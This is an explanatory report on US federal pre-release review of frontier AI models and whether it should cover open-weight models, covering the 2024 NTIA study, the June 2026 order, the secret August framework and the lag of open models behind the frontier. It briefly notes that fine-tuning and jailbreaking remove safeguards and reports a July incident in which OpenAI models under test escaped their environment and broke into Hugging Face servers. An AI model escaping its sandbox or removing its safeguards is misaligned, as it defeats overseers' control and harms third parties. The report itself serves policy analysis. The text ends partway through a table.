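# Should US federal review of frontier AI models extend to open-weight models?

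## Open-weight models, closed models and federal AI policy before 2026

Since August 2026, the United States government has had a voluntary procedure under which developers can submit their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for testing before release. Officials have not decided which models the government should examine, particularly whether to include those that anyone can download. A second question is whether the government may do this by guidance alone, without a new law.

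### Weights and forms of release

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A very large set of numbers inside the model, called its weights, determines the output. The developer sets these numbers by running a training program that adjusts them over a huge number of examples until the model performs its task well. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights, the model's design and suitable computers can run the model without the developer.

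Developers release models in three main ways. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which means the weights stay with the company and its hosts, and users exchange text with the model through a website or programming interface. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is an open-weight model. According to the *Background* chapter of a 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, Mistral published the weights over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A fully open-source model, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can study how the developer made it and try to reproduce it. Many people say "open source" when they mean only that the weights are public.

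Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems at each one. It can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, although NTIA cautions that such terms can be hard to enforce.

Among American companies, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama family. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025 but keeps its flagship GPT models closed. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Anthropic has published no Claude weights. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) have all published the weights of leading models, though Alibaba has held back some of its largest. Because a company may publish some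 models and keep others closed, a rule about open weights has to apply to individual models rather than whole companies.

Publishing a model's weights lets users fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new material. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the original training data lacked. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working attack code. Anyone who removes the safeguards can then share the altered model.

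Safeguards on closed models can also be defeated. Users find wordings that get around a refusal, which is called jailbreaking. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models through the programming interface, and NTIA cites research in which this removed protections from OpenAI's GPT-4. Closed models are still considerably easier to protect, because the developer can add filters outside the model on its own servers and close the accounts of users who abuse it, while neither measure works on a copy running on someone else's machine.

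The second consequence is that publication is effectively permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. However, according to NTIA, users of very large models tend to run them in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to remove them is more likely to work than it would be for a small model on a laptop.

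Third, users can run the model on their own equipment. A hospital or bank does not have to send confidential records to an outside company, and the developer cannot see how people use the model.

Much of the policy debate is about marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow. NTIA considered this risk relative to closed models, to other technology such as internet search, and to open-weight models already in circulation. The debate mainly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and the models it covers change as capabilities improve.

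### The federal bodies involved

No single agency is in charge of AI in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal systems and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The National Cyber Director, currently Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House. President Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made the Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly responsible for designing the review.

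The Commerce Department has the longest experience of testing commercial models. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency, houses the office best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this change of emphasis as part of a wider shift at NIST. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That autumn, the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's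 page. It was called CAISI during most of the events that matter here.

Companies work with CAISI by agreement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Those agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, and they did not cover other frontier companies. CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it also studies foreign models. NIST lists among its recent work an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI can download the weights of such a model once they are public, but testing it before release requires the developer's cooperation.

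It is uncertain how much independence the office will keep. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce, according to the Reuters summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

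### The 2023 order and the study of open weights

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects from civil rights to visas for engineers, and two of its provisions directly concerned open weights.

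The first was a reporting duty for companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets; and escaping human control by deception.

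Two details of the definition matter for open-weight models. A model qualified if someone could easily modify it to show the dangerous ability, even if the released version did not. It also qualified even if the developer had added safeguards, so a company could not take its model out of the category by training it to refuse. That suits open-weight models well, since the people who download one can remove its refusals.

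Companies had to tell the government about three things on a continuing basis:

- their training plans and the security of the training process;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until the Commerce Secretary set new criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster with that capacity, running continuously at full speed, would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

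Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence. Companies did not have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Open-weight developers had to file the same reports as everyone else, although the questions about protecting the weights were plainly written for closed models, since a company that plans to publish its weights has an interest in guarding them only until release.

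The second provision, section 4.6, explicitly addressed open weights. Biden wrote that publishing the weights of a dual-use model could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations on regulation and on voluntary and international arrangements.

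NTIA carried out the study and published it on 30 July 2024. The study concluded that the government should watch for risks but "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence on marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. NTIA argued that a ban would cut off further evidence, because researchers learn about open models by working with them. It proposed that agencies repeatedly collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act when a threshold is crossed. The most restrictive options included requiring a license before release and limiting the public to hosted versions of a model. NTIA warned that such steps would heavily burden open development and should require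 significant evidence of risk.

One measure to watch was the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining it. If closed models are a year ahead, officials have roughly a year to study a new danger before anyone can download a model that poses it. The runway matters because a restriction works best before any open-weight model has the ability, which may be impossible to remove afterwards.

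NTIA acknowledged a difficulty with its own approach, since most research on what open models can do uses models already released and gives limited guidance about future ones. Evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might therefore arrive only after they were published. NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them well.

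NTIA opposed restricting the release of open-weight models on the evidence it had, but it recommended testing some of them first. It advised the government to draw up criteria for deciding which dual-use models should be tested before their developers made the weights widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. This recommendation appears among the steps for gathering evidence, separate from the restrictions, and people who cite the report for the view that Washington should leave open models alone tend to miss it.

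NTIA also doubted that size was a good guide to which models warranted concern. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the executive order's minimum of tens of billions, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools are smaller still. NTIA accepted counts of parameters or computing operations as a first filter, but asked for definitions that also considered a model's demonstrated capabilities.

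### From the revocation to the order on state laws

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the Biden order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days. Accounts often credit the revocation to this second order, whose opening section mentions revoking existing AI policies, but its operative text describes the Biden order as already revoked.

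Order 14179 does not mention open weights. The review was broad enough to cover the NTIA report, which was an action taken under the Biden order, but Trump did not single the report out. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty for both open and closed models.

After DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model with strong reasoning abilities, in January 2025, the debate in Washington over open weights came to be as much about competition with China as about misuse. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says R1 raised the stakes in the debate over open models' role in American innovation.

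The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan recommends policies to federal agencies and does not bind developers. Its section on open-source and open-weight AI, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces from the official text, gives several reasons for favouring such models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier. Businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also saw strategic value in open models, because they might become world standards in some areas of business and research and it wanted those standards to be American.

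The plan left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. Most of its proposed measures concerned access to computing power, such as a financial market where start-ups and universities could buy computing time without long contracts. It also assigned NTIA, which wrote the 2024 study, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

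Elsewhere in the same plan, the White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American companies led the field, it argued, the dangers found in their models would show what foreign adversaries would soon have. It therefore asked CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for such risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and to examine adversaries' models for back doors and other malicious behaviour.

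The evaluation section does not distinguish between open and closed models, and the section on open models does not exempt them from testing. The White House did not specify when an evaluation should take place, or what should happen if CAISI found a serious danger in a model whose developer was about to publish it. NIST describes the leading companies as voluntarily partnering with CAISI to test their most capable models before deployment.

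By the end of the year the administration had turned its attention to the states. The Action Plan had proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes and made a "minimally burdensome" national framework federal policy.

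Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify the most onerous of these laws, and states that had them would lose eligibility for part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked for draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

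This order also does not mention open weights, and it does not assign any agency to test models before release. It could still lead to one federal obligation on developers, because Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

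## What the June 2026 order and the August framework provide

### Mythos Preview and the testing agreements

Trump's June order was in large part a response to one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The company was worried about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities without human guidance, as TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* explains. Early access gave the partners time to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers could get a similar tool. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also helped change the administration's mind.

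The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross heads, held two meetings about Mythos and similar models around the end of April, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. The office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. One of Axios' unnamed sources said this work had begun before Mythos. Economic and technology advisers feared that new rules would make it harder to deploy models, while national security officials feared a major cyberattack using AI.

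By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reported that some officials preferred a weaker arrangement, in which the government would see new models first but could not block their release. The order Trump signed is close to that arrangement.

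Meanwhile, the Commerce Department expanded its existing testing. On 5 May it announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce also said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

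Five leading developers had pre-release testing agreements with the government a month before the June order. The order added a classified standard for deciding which models mattered most, a larger role for the security agencies, and a procedure for giving some organisations access to a model before its public release. The May announcement did not include Meta or Nvidia, which both publish model weights.

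### The abandoned May draft

Trump had been expected to sign an earlier version of the order in May. Technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony, but the administration shelved the draft, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. Trump signed the revised order on 2 June without a ceremony, PBS reported.

The best-documented change from the drafts is the length of the government's access to a model, which fell from 90 days to "up to" 30 in the signed order, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Both versions were largely voluntary. CyberScoop also notes that the signed order includes explicit language that the programme is neither mandatory nor part of a licensing system.

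Companies in the industry and David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, pressed for the change, arguing that the draft would overburden American business. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. The difference is large in an industry where developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over access to the August framework. A company that waited 90 days might see a competitor overtake its model, but it could fit 30 days of government testing around its own final checks.

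Sacks also wrote that participants in the discussions he had joined agreed that the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to each new version of an existing model. The White House likewise said on social media that it was not overseeing all new models. The order contains neither limit and leaves officials to set the threshold for review later. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS that he was concerned about how vaguely the order describes that decision.

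The versions cannot yet be fully compared. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the records at issue in the lawsuit, reports that the government has withheld a seven-page draft dated 24 May, nine days before the signing. According to the official description, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, about legal authorities.

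### How section 3 works

The signed order, Executive Order 14409, has fewer than 1,200 words. Most of it concerns cyber defence and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. The review is in section 3, where Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test for identifying the most capable models and a voluntary procedure for handling them. They had to consult ONCD, the president's science adviser and NIST.

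A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring different models in the same way. Section 3(a) of the order requires the agencies to maintain a classified benchmarking process that measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and to use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a process that companies may assess their own models against. The order does not explain how a company would do that with a classified test.

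The Director of the NSA sets the threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and other Defense Department officials as appropriate. NIST is not on this list, although the agencies must consult it on section 3 as a whole. Its testing office, CAISI, therefore has no guaranteed say in setting the threshold.

The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies could more easily predict whether Biden's reporting duty would apply to them, because its computing threshold was public. The June order instead tests what a model can do, which avoids the weakness that NTIA found in measures of size. That measure is more relevant, but it makes the rule harder for a company to apply to itself.

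Under Section 3(b), the agencies must design the voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still "under development" meets the definition. Trump assigned the NSA Director to set the threshold but did not name an official to answer a developer's question about an individual model. The order does not require developers to ask, and it sets no penalty for not asking.

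**Government access.** If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order counts from the planned release to partners. If a developer planned to give hospitals and banks a model on 1 October, the government's period would end that day, and public release would follow the partners' stage. The order does not set a length for that stage, so public release could come well over 30 days after the government first gets access, or much less than 30 days after if the developer offers only a short period.

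The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These matter to a developer because an unreleased model's weights would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. But the order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or only a connection to a model on the developer's servers. It also contains no procedure for testers to follow if they find something alarming. They could warn the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to delay the release.

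**Trusted partners.** Developers and the government jointly choose which partners get early access. Trump gave two purposes for this access, to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing between applicants. Section 2 offers some guidance. It directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The same section created a clearinghouse, launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the work of finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes.

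Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order can be read as authorising mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. This protects developers who publish weights as well as those who sell access to closed models. However, the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so whether the programme is voluntary in practice depends partly on how officials use those powers. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue under it if the government broke the conditions on access.

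The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. Biden's definition had covered biological weapons, and CAISI still studies them separately. Even if every open-weight developer took part, the biological risks of an open-weight model would not bring it under the June order's definition.

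Section 3 also makes no distinction between open and closed models. It refers throughout to "AI models", and a developer could give the government and then trusted partners early access to a model before posting its weights for everyone. Officials introduced the exemption for open-weight models in the framework they wrote over the summer.

### What is known of the August framework

Data Privacy + Security Insider, a law blog, reported that ONCD sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies returned joint edits. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished on time. The official would not describe its contents, but said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework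 for Covered Models".

On 4 August, White House staff briefed selected companies. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. This is hard to reconcile with the account of joint edits, unless Semafor's sources meant the final version.

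Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework, according to three unnamed sources cited in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's sources confirmed this and added that officials planned a public event to promote the framework later that month. Fortune reported that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but the White House would not disclose who had signed up.

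Almost everything known about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke anonymously. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. According to its sources:

- a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, and open models are excluded;
- models under review stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them;
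- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review;
- companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Trump's order tied the term to a score on a cyber benchmark, whereas the definition Axios' sources described involves broader national security risks. The sources said the framework did not clearly define those risks or "state-of-the-art". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company outside the process cannot check. The preference for nearly finished models means that testers see something close to what the public will get, but the developer has little time left to change it if they find a problem.

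People at the meeting disagreed about how useful it was, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Some thought officials had given little guidance on how the review would work, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

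The withheld records show that officials were clearing partners before they finished the framework. The government listed 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Nearly all are emails to AI companies. The government says it withheld them because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This suggests that a developer proposes organisations from its own customers and officials approve some of them, which would favour organisations already doing business with a leading laboratory.

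Protect Democracy's complaint describes two cases from June. After a Commerce Department directive led to the suspension of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic at first restored access only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated. OpenAI, the group alleges, privately agreed late that month to limit its most advanced models to government-vetted partners. Both cases predate the finished framework, so they show how officials handled early access but not that any company followed the August procedure.

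OpenAI released Astra after the August briefing, so the model would be an obvious candidate for review under the finished framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) mentions the release as one reason for the growing pressure to publish the text, but does not report that OpenAI submitted the model for review. The emails about partners, which continued into September, are better evidence that the programme was operating, although the government's descriptions do not identify the models.

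### The dispute over secrecy

The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, which many people expected to read. The White House official who announced the framework's completion said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reports two other arguments for withholding it, national security and the likelihood that it would keep changing.

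Hardly anyone in the dispute has asked for the benchmark to be published. Publication could show hostile governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold without making them much safer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks the procedure, the terms on which companies take part, the partners' identities and the legal basis, but not the classified tests and thresholds.

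Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, filed an early request for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The act gives the public a right to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. Hammond argued that ONCD and the other agencies could not claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, and that a final agency decision was a clear example of a public record.

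In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the letter. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories accept that the government might have to withhold some passages for security or confidentiality, but ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details.

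The coalition argued that the public needs to see the rules because early access gives the government power to deny or restrict access for everyone else. Section 3 does not grant that power, and publishing the framework would be the simplest way to show whether officials had claimed more power than the order gives them. The coalition also pointed out that Congress was considering AI legislation without seeing the administration's approach.

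The coalition's argument about competition matters most for open-weight models. If only the largest companies know the rules, it wrote, smaller and open-source laboratories are at a disadvantage and the rules may come to suit the companies that helped write them. Gold reported that officials had generally left these smaller developers out of their discussions. Semafor reported industry concern that companies missing from the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the terms. This is a problem on the administration's own account of the programme, since a voluntary review can examine only the models that companies choose to submit.

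Protect Democracy added an argument about safety research, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent groups it had invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed reports. Without the framework, Protect Democracy argues in the complaint, outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the same failure. But those reports came out after the incident, and describing a test in detail beforehand could help a developer prepare a model for it. The comparison supports publishing the general scope of the review more strongly than publishing the tests.

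Democrats in Congress have asked questions too. On the day of the company briefing, five senators complained in a letter that the standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence over the framework.

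Protect Democracy had requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, ONCD withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

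The government relied on three exemptions to withhold the framework itself. The first covers national security information, but only if officials have properly classified it. Using this exemption seems hard to reconcile with the August remark about unclassified material, although the document could contain classified passages or officials could have classified it later. The second covers information protected by another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The third covers privileged material, including presidential communications, legal advice and agencies' internal deliberations. Hammond's argument is strongest against the claim about deliberations, because that privilege generally protects advice given before a decision and not the decision itself.

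Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed. As of early November 2026, the government had not released any of the framework's text.

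## The exemption for open-weight models and when a model counts as frontier

Press accounts of the White House briefing on 4 August agree that the framework left open-weight models out of the review. About a week later, WIRED reported that officials planned to include those that reached the frontier. The plan's effect depends on what "frontier" means and how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

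### The exemption and the plan to narrow it

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the government wanted submissions only from makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Nvidia and other American developers of open-weight models would be exempt. Bloomberg reported that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from testing, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy, who described an exemption for open models in general. The exemption therefore seems to have depended on how a developer released a model, not on the developer's nationality.

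According to Axios, officials also included a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. That clause is narrower than the exemption because it covers only models that have already been released. Officials could keep it and still ask open-weight developers to submit their models for review before release.

It was also unclear whether exempt developers could volunteer their models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could. A company that wanted a government test could still approach CAISI, but it might miss the other part of the programme, early access for trusted partners.

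Officials have not published their reasons for the exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American systems, which would be a simple reason to leave them out. Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the framework had to be flexible, because formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Industry had also been lobbying. Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary in the week before the briefing, though nothing public shows that those meetings led to the exemption. Some officials had wanted to restrict open weights instead. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

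The decision was less firm than the first headlines suggested. According to Mitchell's sources, officials said at the same briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to let open models into the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). PYMNTS thought this would reverse "or at least soften" the earlier position.

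By early December 2026, there was no public sign that officials had carried out the plan, and the administration had published no revised framework. A late-November Reuters story, printed in The Straits Times as *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, mentioned the summer's exemption but no change to it. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models.

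A government can support open-weight models and also test the strongest of them, as NTIA had recommended in 2024, so that statement does not settle the matter. It suggests, though, that officials were in no hurry. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. On the available evidence, the exemption still stands, and officials reportedly intend to replace it.

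### Two meanings of "frontier level"

Officials could set a relative threshold, under which a model counts as frontier if it comes close enough to the best one available at the time. They could also set an absolute threshold by naming a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. The review would then cover every model with that ability, no matter how many there are.

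The June order's classified benchmark looks absolute because the NSA sets a threshold score, although it can change that score later. Press accounts of the August framework use the relative phrase "state-of-the-art". The condition WIRED reported also sounds relative, because it compares open models with the strongest closed systems.

"State of the art" is a relative term, and it is already hard to apply to closed models. Ramkumar's sources said developers and the White House might disagree about which models qualified. They expected the term to cover the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought those from Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it.

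Companies could not have predicted the government's decisions in June from a published score either. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI went ahead with its release, while export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access. The government may have had other reasons for treating the two differently, but it did not explain them.

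The choice between the two kinds of threshold matters more for open-weight models because the best of them have consistently trailed the best closed models.

### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually express the gap in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, matching the 3.4-month-older GPT-5.4. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. A model can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable if the leader has just improved a lot.

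Others have used different tests. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes several estimates based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

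In May, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI then tested that model separately on general and cyber tasks. CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time.

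Two other organisations have measured the cyber gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). It also tested them in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. Epoch AI built a separate cyber index, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

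| Source | Date | Type of test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
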